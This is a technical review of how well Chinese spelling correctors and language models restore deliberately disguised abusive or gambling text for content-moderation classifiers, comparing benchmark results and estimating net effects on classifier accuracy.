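Good correctors fully restore most sentences with natural typos, at least in the kinds of writing they were trained on. They restore disguised abuse much less often, and several correctors score lower on it than a program that leaves the text unchanged. The apparent size of the gap depends on how researchers measure it.

### Scoring a restoration

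Suppose a corrector receives three sentences meaning "keep away from gambling", "there's a traffic jam today" and "I want to eat an apple".

| Input | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 远离堵搏 | 远离赌搏 | 远离赌博 |
| 今天堵车 | 今天赌车 | 今天堵车 |
| 我想吃平果 | 我想吃苹果 | 我想吃苹果 |

Character-level scores count individual characters. The corrector made three changes and two were right, so its precision is two thirds. It restored two of the three wrong characters in the input, so its recall is also two thirds, and its F1 score is 67.

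Sentence-level scores give credit only when the whole sentence is correct, so the half-restored 远离赌搏 gets no credit. The corrector changed three sentences and got one right (precision 33%). It restored one of the two faulty sentences (recall 50%), which gives an F1 score of 40%.

Some papers add a detection score, which counts any change to a wrong character as a success, even if the replacement is also wrong. The F1 scores below are for correction. Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all characters in the output that are right, which is 11 out of 13 in this example. Accuracy is high even for a useless corrector, because most characters are right to begin with. A program that changed nothing would have an accuracy of 10 out of 13 and an F1 score of zero.

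### Natural typos

In 2025, Qiao and colleagues tested their mixture of a small and a large model, and each model alone, on five collections. The small model here is ReLM, and the large one is the language model Baichuan2 with Simple-CSC's method. The first three numeric columns are sentence-level F1 scores.

| Test collection | Kind of text | ReLM | Simple-CSC | Mixture | Clean sentences changed by the mixture |
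|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGHAN (revised) | Essays | 71.8 | 59.1 | 73.9 | 9.2% |
| CSCD-NS | Social media posts | 77.3 | 62.7 | 79.9 | 8.4% |
| MCSCSet | Medical sentences | 87.0 | 67.2 | 91.7 | 1.1% |
| ECSpell | Law, medicine, official documents | 92.3 | 85.4 | 97.1 | 2.1% |
| LEMON | Seven fields | 50.6 | 53.2 | 61.0 | 5.6% |

Of the five collections, only LEMON has no training set of its own, and ReLM does far worse on it than on the other four. LEMON is probably the best guide for someone who wants to filter a new kind of message.

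The ECSpell scores are too high. Qiao and colleagues found that many of its test sentences also occur in the training sets with a different typo, so a model can memorise the right answer. These repeats make up 52.7% of the legal training set, 19.3% of the medical one and 28.2% of the one for official documents. Without them, ReLM's sentence-level F1 score fell from 96.2 to 71.0 on legal texts, from 90.2 to 70.3 on medical texts and from 90.4 to 77.7 on official documents, though part of the fall is probably due to having less training data. Simple-CSC, which needs no training, scored 83.7, 82.0 and 90.5 on the same texts. The repeats may also have inflated the gain from masking correct characters during training, which was especially large on ECSpell's legal texts.

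The original labels in the SIGHAN test sets are unreliable. Researchers re-annotated the sets in 2023, and Qiao and colleagues report scores on both versions of the 2015 set. SCOPE's sentence-level F1 score is 81.0 with the old labels and 76.0 with the new ones. Its precision is almost identical, but its recall drops from 83.5% to 73.5%, and the share of clean sentences it changed drops from 11.3% to 7.0%. Three other correctors show the same pattern. The original annotators probably overlooked real errors and labelled those sentences clean, so correctors were penalised for fixing the errors but not for missing them.

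A high SIGHAN score is also a poor guide to performance on other kinds of text. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (Tian and Zhou, 2025) compares the sentence-level F1 of five correctors on SIGHAN 2015, ECSpell's legal texts and MCSCSet.

| Corrector | Type | SIGHAN 2015 | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KenLM | Counts of character sequences | 31.5 | 37.6 | 33.2 |
| ERNIE | BERT-type tagger | 83.8 | 33.6 | 13.2 |
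| MacBERT | BERT-type tagger | 83.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-CTC | Large language model | 49.2 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B | Large language model | 63.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 |

The two BERT-type correctors are far ahead on SIGHAN, but on legal and medical texts they score below KenLM, which uses the oldest method of the five. Tian and Zhou call these models brittle, but the models' training seems to matter more than their design. A BERT model that Qiao and colleagues fine-tuned on MCSCSet's own training sentences scored 87.6 on the medical test, where ERNIE scored 13.2. The large models' near-perfect results may also reflect their training, since Tian and Zhou trained them on data from the same legal and medical collections.

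Training differences also make it hard to compare scores between papers. On CSCD, the collection of social media posts, Tian and colleagues report character-level F1 scores of 59.6 for their own model, 54.4 for GPT-4 and 25.5 for BERT. Qiao and colleagues report 79.3 for a BERT model trained on millions of synthetic errors and fine-tuned on 30,000 sentences from CSCD.

In a filter, a corrector's damage to clean text matters as much as its repairs. On the revised 2015 SIGHAN set, ReLM alone changed 8.3% of clean sentences and the mixture changed 4.1%. At the lower rate, a site with a million clean one-sentence messages a day would alter 41,000 of them. The rate varies with the kind of writing. In LEMON, the mixture changed 1.3% of clean sentences from contracts, 9.8% of those from novels and 11.6% of those about games. Online chat is probably closer to the novels and games text than to the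 contracts.

Qiao and colleagues also scored each type of error separately. On the revised 2015 set, the mixture's character-level F1 score was 87.2 for errors with the same pinyin as the right character, 83.5 for similar shapes and 60.3 for unrelated characters. Simple-CSC scored 74.5, 68.8 and 12.7 respectively. Both swaps in 堵搏 keep the pinyin, so they are the type that correctors handle best.

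But 堵搏 has two wrong characters side by side, and correctors do worse when a sentence contains several typos. The 2022 paper on CRASpell, a BERT-based corrector, attributes this to the context, since each typo in such a sentence has at least one other wrong character around it. CRASpell's training therefore adds extra errors around the typos in the training sentences and teaches the model to give similar outputs for the noisier version and the original. The model can also copy the typed character, which is meant to make it less likely to replace a valid expression with a more common one. The usual benchmarks hardly test sentences with several typos, because their test sets average only 0.5 to 1.5 errors per sentence.

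### Disguised words

The most direct test of spelling correctors on disguised text comes from Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!* They used two collections of Chinese social media posts:

- **ToxiCloakCN** has 4,586 texts. Its creators took posts from an older collection of toxic language and used a program called JioNLP to replace listed words with sound-alikes. Ma and colleagues cleaned up the word list by hand, which left 387 words. They excluded a version of the data that uses emojis.
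- **COLD** contains posts about race, gender and region, which its creators found by searching for keywords. Ma and colleagues disguised 115 of those keywords with JioNLP and tested on 10,415 texts. Many of these words are presumably ordinary topic words rather than insults. In one post, for example, 女生 ("girl") became 女省.

A program therefore made the disguises in both collections, although the original posts came from real users.

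Ma and colleagues tested SCOPE unmodified and after fine-tuning on 2,790 abusive posts, which they had disguised with the same program. None of these posts came from the COLD test data, but many of the disguised words were the same as in the tests. They ran Simple-CSC unmodified. They also used a short prompt to ask three language models to correct the disguised characters in sensitive text and keep its length the same. The last row of the table shows the score for leaving every text unchanged.

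| Corrector | ToxiCloakCN: sentence F1 | Character F1 | Character accuracy | COLD: sentence F1 | Character F1 | Character accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 6.3 | 2.2 | 78.8% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 76.8% |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned | 27.0 | 11.7 | 80.0% | 59.2 | 35.8 | 81.3% |
| Simple-CSC | 41.3 | 43.8 | 98.0% | 57.4 | 69.3 | 97.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B, prompted | 2.2 | 0.8 | 92.4% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 90.8% |
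| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 20.2 | 8.6 | 82.6% | 32.0 | 26.8 | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 16.0 | 9.7 | 86.6% | 29.5 | 29.9 | 86.7% |
| No changes | 0 | 0 | 97.4% | 0 | 0 | 93.7% |

SCOPE had a character-level F1 score of 78.1 on ordinary spelling data but 2.2 on the disguised text in ToxiCloakCN. A purpose-built system by Ma and colleagues reached 75.0 on ToxiCloakCN, so it was possible to undo the disguises.

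The figures in the last row follow from the share of disguised characters, about 2.6% in ToxiCloakCN and 6.3% in COLD. Leaving ToxiCloakCN unchanged gives a character accuracy of 97.4%, well above SCOPE's 78.8%. Of the six correctors in the table, only Simple-CSC does better than leaving the text unchanged, and its advantage on ToxiCloakCN is about half a point.

The following figures, calculated from the published F1 and accuracy scores, show how many disguised characters each corrector restored and how many correct characters it changed.

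| Corrector | ToxiCloakCN: disguised characters restored | Right characters changed | COLD: disguised characters restored | Right characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 9% | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned | 51% | 19% | 82% | 19% |
| Simple-CSC | 30% | 0.2% | 54% | 0.1% |
| Baichuan2-7B, prompted | 1% | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 31% | 16% | 47% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 28% | 12% | 45% | 10% |

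The 19% for SCOPE is suspiciously high, and it barely changes with fine-tuning or between the two collections. On COLD, the fine-tuned version changed every disguised character and nothing else in 63.5% of texts, so all its wrong changes must be in the other 36.5%. Unless those texts are much longer than the rest, it would have had to change about half of their correct characters, which no sensible spelling corrector does. More likely, the program cut off some outputs or dropped a character, which would make every later position count as a change.

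If so, 2.2 makes SCOPE look more destructive than it is. But the original SCOPE still restored few disguised characters. The fine-tuned version restored 51% of those in ToxiCloakCN, so the comparison must have worked for at least 51% of them. If the fault affected both versions equally, the original restored at most 18% of the disguised characters for which the comparison worked.

The same problem may affect the prompted models, which can easily add or drop a character even when told to keep the length. Baichuan2's result is not very informative in any case, because Ma and colleagues used the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions. It got 39.9% of ToxiCloakCN texts entirely right but had an F1 score of only 2.2, so nearly all of those texts had nothing to correct.

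Prompting may also be a poor way to use a language model for spelling correction. With the base version of Baichuan2, Simple-CSC fixed 61.0% of the natural typos in the revised 2015 SIGHAN set. When Qiao and colleagues replaced the base version with the chat version and a correction prompt, that share fell to 45.2%.

Simple-CSC has a much smaller performance gap between natural typos and disguises than SCOPE does. Its character-level F1 score was 68.7 on the revised 2015 SIGHAN set and 69.3 on COLD, although the COLD test used a larger version of Baichuan2. The score dropped only on ToxiCloakCN, to 43.8. When Simple-CSC failed there, it usually left the disguise in place and did little harm to the rest of the text.

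Automatic scoring probably underrates all these systems, because it accepts only the original wording. For example, one system changed 女省 to 女性 ("women") instead of 女生 ("girl"), which counts as a failure even though the difference would hardly affect a classifier. Ma and colleagues therefore had three people check 200 texts from ToxiCloakCN for remaining disguises. By majority vote, 77% of Simple-CSC's outputs had none, while the system exactly restored 63.6% of the texts in the full collection. The human check did not cover damage to other words, so the two figures measure slightly different things.

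A smaller test used look-alike characters in place of sound-alikes. Simple-CSC got 67.9% of texts right, slightly more than with sound-alikes.

### Pinyin, initials and split characters

Ma and colleagues tested only substitutions that keep the length of the text, but *Learning from Mistakes* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) includes disguises that change it. Four of its test sets cover pinyin spellings, initials (only the first letter or letters of the pinyin), split characters and a mixture of the three. Each has 1,000 sentences, about half of which contain errors. The table gives F1 scores for the general-purpose correctors and for GPT-3.5 with ten worked examples in its prompt. PLOME is a BERT-type model whose general training included sound-alike and look-alike errors, and MDCSpell combines a network that detects errors with one that corrects them.

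| Corrector | Pinyin | Initials | Split characters | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 33.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 28.3 |
| Soft-Masked BERT | 34.5 | 46.8 | 50.6 | 25.8 |
| MDCSpell | 34.6 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 27.0 |
| PLOME | 59.7 | 35.1 | 3.2 | 48.8 |
| BERT with masked fine-tuning | 32.8 | 31.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| ReLM | – | 47.9 | – | 43.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 19.4 |

Feng and colleagues don't state whether they fine-tuned each corrector on each kind of disguise, but the scores suggest that they did. They had between 23,000 and 27,000 training sentences for every kind, and a BERT model trained only on ordinary typos could hardly score 54.4 on split characters, where two characters have to become one. If so, the table shows how well general-purpose models do after training on a disguise, and the same models trained only on ordinary typos would do worse. Even with this training, none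 of them scored above 60. The specialised model that Feng and colleagues built scored 81.2 on the mixed set.

Most of the failures were deliberate substitutions left uncorrected. A model with ordinary fine-tuning made 636 under-corrections and 151 over-corrections on the pinyin set, and 522 and 124 on the mixed set. The counts were closer on split characters, at 286 and 131.

A fifth test set also included inserted, deleted and swapped characters and look-alike Unicode symbols. BERT's score fell to 15.8, and Feng and colleagues report that PLOME, ReLM and BERT with masked fine-tuning could not handle such errors at all.

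### Language models of 2026

Newer models are much better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o at restoring disguised text. In *RiskChainBench*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 3,600 artificial messages like those that lure people to gambling or fraud sites. A program had disguised each message with some combination of sound-alikes, look-alikes, split characters, inserted emoji codes and altered web addresses. The models had to write out the original message, state its purpose and name the address. The character error rate is the number of edits needed to turn the model's version into the original, divided by the original's length.

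| Model | Everything right | Web address right | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.3% | 94.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 95.2% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 92.9% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.6% | 84.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.7% | 73.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 72.2% | 10.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 38.4% | 62.9% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 25.3% | 39.1% | 11.8% |
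| Kimi K2.5 | 19.9% | 39.9% | 17.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16.1% | 35.2% | 20.2% |

The top four models get nearly every character right, even in messages where the disguise has changed the length. The other six have error rates around ten times as high. Progress has been fast within model families. Kimi K2.6 fully restored 16.1% of messages, and Kimi K3 fully restored 65.6%. A model with a low character error rate can still fail to restore the part that matters. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 made about the same number of character errors, but Kimi K3 got the address wrong three times as often.

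These results are not directly comparable with those of Ma and colleagues, whose texts came from real users and included many undisguised ones. Every message here was disguised, so the test doesn't measure how often the same models would alter a harmless one.

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on two visual disguises. One splits characters into their parts, and the other builds them from similar-looking symbols in other scripts, such as the Japanese カロ for 加 ("add"). Two people identified 99.1% of the disguised characters when shown them one at a time, without context.

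The models had to copy what they saw, write the intended message and judge whether it was harmful. Between 17% and 34% of responses failed at the copying step, depending on how strictly Wang and colleagues compared the texts. In another 10% to 15%, the model copied the text well enough but didn't recover the message. Some of the 2026 models therefore still have trouble with characters that people almost always recognise.

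### Why disguised words are harder

The frequency of errors does not explain the gap. Disguised characters make up 2.6% of ToxiCloakCN, about the same as the share of wrong characters in the revised 2015 SIGHAN set. Disguised characters are more than twice as common in COLD, yet every corrector except the prompted Baichuan2 restored a larger share of them.

The evidence is strongest for **unfamiliar words** as a cause of poor correction. Simple-CSC restored 54% of disguised characters in COLD, where the targets were search keywords, and 30% in ToxiCloakCN, where the targets came from a list of toxic words. The same program made both sets of disguises. The collections also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the results for natural typos are consistent with it. ERNIE's score of 13.2 on medical sentences shows that a change of subject can make a corrector perform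 badly even without an attacker.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand abusive posts raised the share of characters SCOPE restored on ToxiCloakCN from 9% to 51%. SCOPE could have learned the posts' vocabulary, the substitutions that JioNLP makes, or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. Ma and colleagues attribute the language models' failures to limited knowledge of disguised abuse. Safety training might also make a chat model reluctant to write out an insult, but they did not test this.

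**Several changes in one word** should make it harder to restore, as the worked example of 堵搏 suggested. The CRASpell paper measured this effect for natural typos. For disguises it is still an inference, because Ma and colleagues did not report separate scores for words with one and two changed characters.

**Which words are disguised** probably also affects restoration, because disguises fall on the words that decide the label, and the rest of the sentence often doesn't reveal them. The closest measurement is of models' decisions rather than restoration. In tests by Wang and colleagues, models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when the decisive words were disguised and 81.6% when only the other words were.

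A corrector that must return as many characters as it receives cannot correctly restore text whose **length has changed**. PLOME, for example, scored 59.7 on the pinyin set and 3.2 on split characters. It may have earned most of the 59.7 on the ordinary sound-alike and look-alike errors that the pinyin set also contains.

Slang can turn a disguised spelling into a normal one. Ma and colleagues give the example of 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken"), which began as a sound-alike for 垃圾 ("rubbish") and is now more common on social media than the original. A language model trained on many such posts will presumably rate 辣鸡 as plausible and leave it unchanged. No study here measured how often that happens.

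Slang also makes the tests less reliable, because users had already disguised some words in the original posts. One post in ToxiCloakCN contained a mocking pun on the word for "women's rights". JioNLP replaced the pun with a sound-alike that happened to be the word's ordinary spelling, which the scoring then counted as an error.

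## Whether correction improves the classifier's decisions

Restoration scores count every character equally, but a classifier's decision often depends on one or two words, so a high restoration score does not guarantee better labels. Few published tests on Chinese text measure the effect on labels. In the most detailed one, general-purpose correctors barely helped with disguised messages and did some harm to ordinary ones.

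### Why a better text need not mean a better label

*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a partial repair was enough to restore the classifier's original decision. A book review insulted the author and called the novel rubbish, and the classifier labelled it abusive with 98.3% confidence. An attack program then altered both insults and put a stray letter into a third word, after which the classifier labelled the review normal with 71.3% confidence. The corrector removed the letter and restored the first insult, but it left 垃极, a garbled form of 垃圾 ("rubbish"). The classifier then labelled the corrected review abusive with 74.2% confidence.

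A wrong edit does the most damage when it adds or removes a word that the classifier relies on. For example, changing 堵车 ("traffic jam") to 赌车 adds a gambling term, and replacing a gambling term with a more common word may let an advert through. Most other edits don't affect the label. A gambling filter should give 我想吃平果 ("I want to eat an apple", with one typo) the same label whether or not the corrector fixes the typo.

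### Adding up four outcomes

To work out the net effect, it helps to sort messages by what the corrector did to them.

| Outcome | What the corrector changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored | Only wrong characters, each to the right one | 远离堵搏 → 远离赌博 |
| Left alone | Nothing | 远离堵搏 → 远离堵搏 |
| Miscorrected | Only wrong characters, at least one of them to another wrong one | 远离堵搏 → 远离堵伯 |
| Over-corrected | At least one right character | 今天堵车 → 今天赌车 |

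Every message falls into exactly one row. A partial repair such as 远离赌搏 counts as restored, because the corrector made no new mistakes. Accuracy after correction is then a weighted sum:

A = p_R × a_R + p_L × a_L + p_M × a_M + p_O × a_O

The letters stand for the outcomes restored, left alone, miscorrected and over-corrected. Each p is the share of messages with a given outcome, and each a is the share of those messages that the classifier labels correctly afterwards.

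Suppose, using invented numbers, that a site receives 10,000 messages, 500 of them disguised. The corrector restores half of the disguised messages, leaves 40% alone and miscorrects 10%. It also over-corrects 4% of the other 9,500 messages.

| Outcome | Messages | Right labels before | Right labels after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored | 250 | 100 (40%) | 225 (90%) | +125 |
| Left alone | 9,320 | 8,744 (93.8%) | 8,744 (93.8%) | 0 |
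| Miscorrected | 50 | 20 (40%) | 15 (30%) | −5 |
| Over-corrected | 380 | 361 (95%) | 323 (85%) | −38 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,225 (92.3%) | 9,307 (93.1%) | +82 |

In the formula, this is

A = 0.025 × 0.90 + 0.932 × 0.938 + 0.005 × 0.30 + 0.038 × 0.85 = 0.931

The corrector adds 50 percentage points to accuracy on the messages it restores, but only 0.8 points overall, because only 500 of the 10,000 messages are disguised. Those 500 gain 120 correct labels in total, or 0.24 each, while the other 9,500 lose 38, or 0.004 each. The gains and losses would cancel out at 60 undisguised messages for every disguised one. On a site with a smaller share of disguised messages than that, the corrector would lower overall accuracy, though the site might still want it if a missed advert matters more than a false alarm.

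The corrector leaves most messages alone, and the classifier's decisions on these don't change because it receives the same text as before. To predict a corrector's effect, a site's operators need to know how often each of the other three outcomes occurs and what each does to the label. Restoration tests measure only how often they occur.

### The TextShield tests

Li and colleagues collected 20,000 social media texts for detecting abuse and another 20,000 for detecting pornography, with equal numbers of toxic and normal texts in each set. The texts average about 40 characters. For each task they trained two small neural classifiers, TextCNN and BiLSTM, which process text character by character.

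They compared three correctors: Pycorrector, which was an n-gram system in the version they used; TextCorrector, a commercial service from Baidu; and their own model, which they trained on deliberately disguised text.

The first test used ordinary texts that no one had altered for the experiment.

| Corrector | Abuse: TextCNN | Abuse: BiLSTM | Pornography: TextCNN | Pornography: BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
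| None | 88% | 86% | 90% | 87% |
| Pycorrector | 84% | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| TextCorrector | 85% | 83% | 90% | 87% |
| Purpose-trained | 87% | 84% | 89% | 86% |

Pycorrector lowered accuracy in all four columns. Li and colleagues examined the errors and found that both general-purpose correctors had misidentified some toxic words as misspellings and replaced them. This mistake is predictable in an n-gram system because it flags rare sequences as possible errors, and abusive and pornographic words are rare in most general text.

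Each test set had 2,000 texts, so a four-point drop is about 80 extra mistakes. If all of them were missed abuse, correction made the classifier miss about another 8% of the abusive texts. The one-point drops with the purpose-trained corrector amount to about 20 texts each and could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues then checked how well the correctors restored texts that a program had disguised. They measured the word error rate, which here is the number of edits still needed per character of the original. For the abuse task, the rate was 0.198 without correction, or about one edit for every five characters. Pycorrector raised it to 0.223, leaving the texts further from the originals than before. TextCorrector lowered it to 0.181, and the purpose-trained model lowered it to 0.051.

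### Disguises by real users

The third test used 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic texts that real social media users had disguised. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that most evaluations use disguises made by fixed rules, which are less inventive than those of real users. This collection is therefore still valuable despite its age. In the table, the word error rates cover all the texts, and the accuracies cover those with a single change.

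| Corrector | Abuse: word error rate | TextCNN | BiLSTM | Pornography: word error rate | TextCNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.292 | 48.8% | 35.0% | 0.337 | 49.6% | 47.7% |
| Pycorrector | 0.319 | 49.1% | 35.6% | 0.349 | 50.4% | 47.5% |
| TextCorrector | 0.291 | 49.8% | 35.6% | 0.304 | 56.8% | 46.5% |
| Purpose-trained | 0.122 | 85.7% | 80.1% | 0.197 | 90.9% | 85.6% |

The general-purpose correctors made almost no difference to abuse detection. The purpose-trained model raised TextCNN's accuracy on abuse by 37 points. It did about as well on heavily disguised texts, with 83.6% accuracy on those with more than three changes.

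In several cases, how well a corrector restored the texts did not match how well the classifiers performed on them. Pycorrector moved the abusive texts further from the originals, yet TextCNN's accuracy rose slightly overall and by three points on texts with more than three changes. TextCorrector brought the pornographic texts closer to the originals, which raised TextCNN's accuracy by seven points but lowered BiLSTM's by one. The purpose-trained model left more errors in the pornographic texts than in the abusive ones, but both classifiers did better on the pornographic texts.

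These test sets contain only toxic texts, so "accuracy" means recall, the share of toxic texts that the classifier caught. A program that flagged every message would score 100%. Any edit that makes a text seem more toxic counts as an improvement, which could explain Pycorrector's small gains. The test on ordinary texts partly checks for false alarms, but it doesn't cover harmless messages with wordplay, slang or several typos, where a corrector has more chances to make a wrong edit.

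The share of lost accuracy that correction recovered is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues' table of results doesn't include the classifiers' accuracy on the users' texts they restored by hand. If TextCNN would have caught 88% of the restored abusive texts, the same as its accuracy on ordinary texts, the purpose-trained model recovered about 94% of the loss and Pycorrector less than 1%.

The break-even calculation gives a similar contrast. Pycorrector gained 0.3 points on users' disguised abuse and lost 4 points on ordinary text, so disguised messages would have to make up 93% of the total for the gain to offset the loss. For the purpose-trained model, which gained 37 points and lost one, the figure is just under 3%. Both estimates assume that the loss on real traffic would match the loss on the test set, half of which was abusive. If correction mostly damages toxic words, a site with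 little abuse would lose less.

### Which repairs helped

The most common disguises in the users' texts were inserted characters and pinyin spellings. Pycorrector, an n-gram corrector that only swaps one character for another, can't undo either, so it had little chance of correcting much of this material. Its result is therefore weak evidence about how well it handles character substitutions like 堵搏, and even weaker evidence about later neural correctors, which use the whole sentence as context.

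The purpose-trained model wasn't good at correcting sound-alike substitutions such as 堵搏 either. It corrected fewer than 20% of them in the abusive texts and fewer than 30% in the pornographic ones, but more than 60% of the insertions. Much of its benefit to the classifier probably came from changes that aren't spelling correction in the strict sense, such as removing inserted characters.

Li and colleagues argue that an enhanced classifier, which also receives information about each character's sound and shape, can handle the remaining disguises once the corrector has fixed one or two. On users' abusive texts with a single change, the best version of that classifier was 79.0% accurate without a corrector and 92.3% accurate with the purpose-trained one. The ordinary TextCNN was 85.7% accurate with the same corrector. A classifier that can recognise some disguises on its own therefore needs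 less correction, but still benefits from it.

### The LIMIT tests

Feng and colleagues tested their own corrector, LIMIT, as a preprocessing step for a BERT classifier. LIMIT is a neural model, trained on artificially corrupted sentences, that rewrites the whole text and can change its length. They used a program to alter the test texts, changing about 15% of the characters on average. The changes included sound-alikes, look-alikes, pinyin, split characters, insertions, deletions and swaps. They did not alter the classifier's training data.

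The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how much of the lost accuracy LIMIT recovered.

| Test collection | Task | Unaltered | Altered | Altered, then corrected | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Offensive or not | 93.1% | 80.5% | 82.4% | 15% |
| TNEWS | News topic | 66.6% | 65.4% | 66.0% | 50% |
| CMNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 80.8% | 77.5% | 79.1% | 48% |
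| AFQMC | Whether two questions mean the same | 75.1% | 72.4% | 72.4% | 0% |
| IFLYTEK | Category of a long text | 58.4% | 56.2% | 59.7% | 159% |

Of the datasets, COLD is the closest to content moderation. It had by far the largest loss, 12.6 points, and LIMIT recovered only 1.9 of them, or about 15%. LIMIT recovered 50% of the loss on TNEWS, but that was only 0.6 points.

The gains given in the paper's text differ from those in its table for three of the five collections. For AFQMC, the gain in the text is 1.9 points, but accuracy in the table is the same with and without LIMIT. For CMNLI and IFLYTEK, the gains in the text are 3.1 and 2.5 points, but those calculated from the table are 1.6 and 3.5. All five gains in the text equal the difference between LIMIT and CreAT, a rival method that retrains the classifier on altered examples. The text therefore appears to compare LIMIT with CreAT,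 and only the table shows how much correction added to the undefended classifier's accuracy.

Some figures in the table are also odd. On IFLYTEK, the classifier is more accurate on the corrected texts than on the originals. This may be chance, or the corrector may have made some texts easier to classify. On unaltered text, accuracy is identical with and without LIMIT in all five collections. But LIMIT over-corrected 24 to 43 of the 1,000 texts in each of four restoration tests, so it would be surprising if it never affected accuracy. Feng and colleagues may have repeated the classifier's own scores. If so, the table gives no information about the harm done by over-correction.

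The COLD row is also doubtful, so the 15% is only a rough figure. BERT and four versions of it trained with different defensive methods all have 93.1% accuracy on the unaltered texts and 80.5% on the altered ones, although their scores differ on the other tasks.

LIMIT did much better in English. On film-review sentences that 14 attack methods had altered, BERT's accuracy at judging sentiment was 32.3% alone and 66.2% with LIMIT correcting the text first. However, the undefended score came from another paper, so the two classifiers may not have been the same. The attacks were also designed to cause mistakes, whereas the Chinese test changed characters without regard to their effect on the classifier. Random changes often miss the words that decide the label, which may be why accuracy on TNEWS fell by only 1.2 points.

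Feng and colleagues also added LIMIT's two refinements one at a time. The first, an extra training step that uses the model's own mistakes, raised the F1 score for restoring text with mixed disguises from 75.2 to 75.6 and the classifier's accuracy on CMNLI from 77.5% to 78.8%. The second, a change in how the corrector chooses its output, raised the F1 score much more, to 81.2, but raised accuracy only to 79.1%. The two measures come from different texts, so they needn't rise by similar amounts. But a developer who chose refinements by restoration score alone would have rejected the first, even though it helped the classifier more than the second did.

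### What is known about later spelling correctors

Few published tests put a neural spelling corrector in front of a Chinese classifier, and LIMIT is a broader kind of corrector than models such as SCOPE or Simple-CSC. Ma and colleagues ran SCOPE and Simple-CSC on disguised abuse but scored only the restored text, not a classifier's decisions about it. Yang and colleagues asked language models whether disguised text was toxic, without correcting it first.

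In the restoration results, Simple-CSC changed about 0.1% of the correct characters in COLD and 0.2% in ToxiCloakCN. If these wrong edits occur independently, a 40-character message has roughly a 4% chance of containing at least one at the COLD rate and an 8% chance at the ToxiCloakCN rate.

On COLD, Simple-CSC also restored about half of the disguised characters, so both rates are close to those in the invented example. Simple-CSC might therefore bring a modest net gain on a site with many disguises. But this estimate depends on the invented label accuracies, especially the ten-point loss on over-corrected messages. That loss would be smaller if the wrong edits mostly change names and other words that don't affect the label, and much larger on toxic messages if the corrector tends to replace toxic words, as Pycorrector did.

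### Retraining the classifier instead

Correction should also be compared with training the classifier to recognise disguised words. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier this way in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, but did not test a corrector. They selected 10,000 sentences from COLD and replaced words with alternatives that Google's Chinese keyboard offers for the same typed input. For example, 东北 ("the northeast") became 东百. They also rearranged some sentences, then discarded those whose meaning had changed too much. They added 7,000 of the resulting sentences to the classifier's ordinary training data and kept 3,000 for testing.

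A BERT classifier with ordinary training had an accuracy of 81.5% on the standard COLD test and 80.7% on the disguised sentences. With the extra training, its accuracy was 82.2% and 82.8%. The disguises had lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, so there was little to recover. The drop was perhaps small because many of the disguised words name a group or region and occur in both offensive and harmless posts. The 81.5% is far below the 93.1% that Feng and colleagues report for BERT on unaltered COLD texts, so the two studies probably differ in their data or training.

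The losses were larger on ToxiCloakCN. The table shows the scores of three language models after fine-tuning on COLD alone and after fine-tuning on both COLD and the disguised sentences.

| Model | COLD only: plain text | COLD only: disguised | With disguised examples: plain text | With disguised examples: disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 | 59.9 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Mistral | 69.1 | 54.7 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
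| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3 | 62.4 | 70.1 | 72.5 |

Retraining more than made up the loss for these models and for the three others that Wu and colleagues tested. A different program had made the disguises in ToxiCloakCN, so the models had not just memorised one set of substitutions. Scores on plain text also rose slightly. Retraining did much better than LIMIT did on COLD, but the classifiers, texts and disguises all differ, so a fair comparison would require running both defences on the same messages.

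After retraining, all six models scored higher on disguised text than on plain text, possibly because they had learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of offence. People have little reason to disguise a harmless word, so this clue can be useful, but a corrector removes it by restoring the ordinary spelling.

The same clue can mislead a classifier. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a retrained model flagged a harmless sentence about liking youthful faces. For the test, the last character of 婴儿肥 ("baby fat") was replaced with the sound-alike 废 ("waste"), and a word for East Asians was altered. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was too sensitive to altered words connected with race. A corrector that restored both words would have given the classifier an ordinary sentence about looks.

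## Building a corrector for deliberate substitutions

A corrector trained on ordinary typos learns little about which words people disguise and how. Developers can provide that information as training examples or as a list of words to search for. Training examples can cover every kind of disguise, including those that change the length of the text, but the corrector does worse when real disguises differ from the examples. A word list makes repairs more accurate but doesn't help with words that aren't on it.

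### Training on generated attacks

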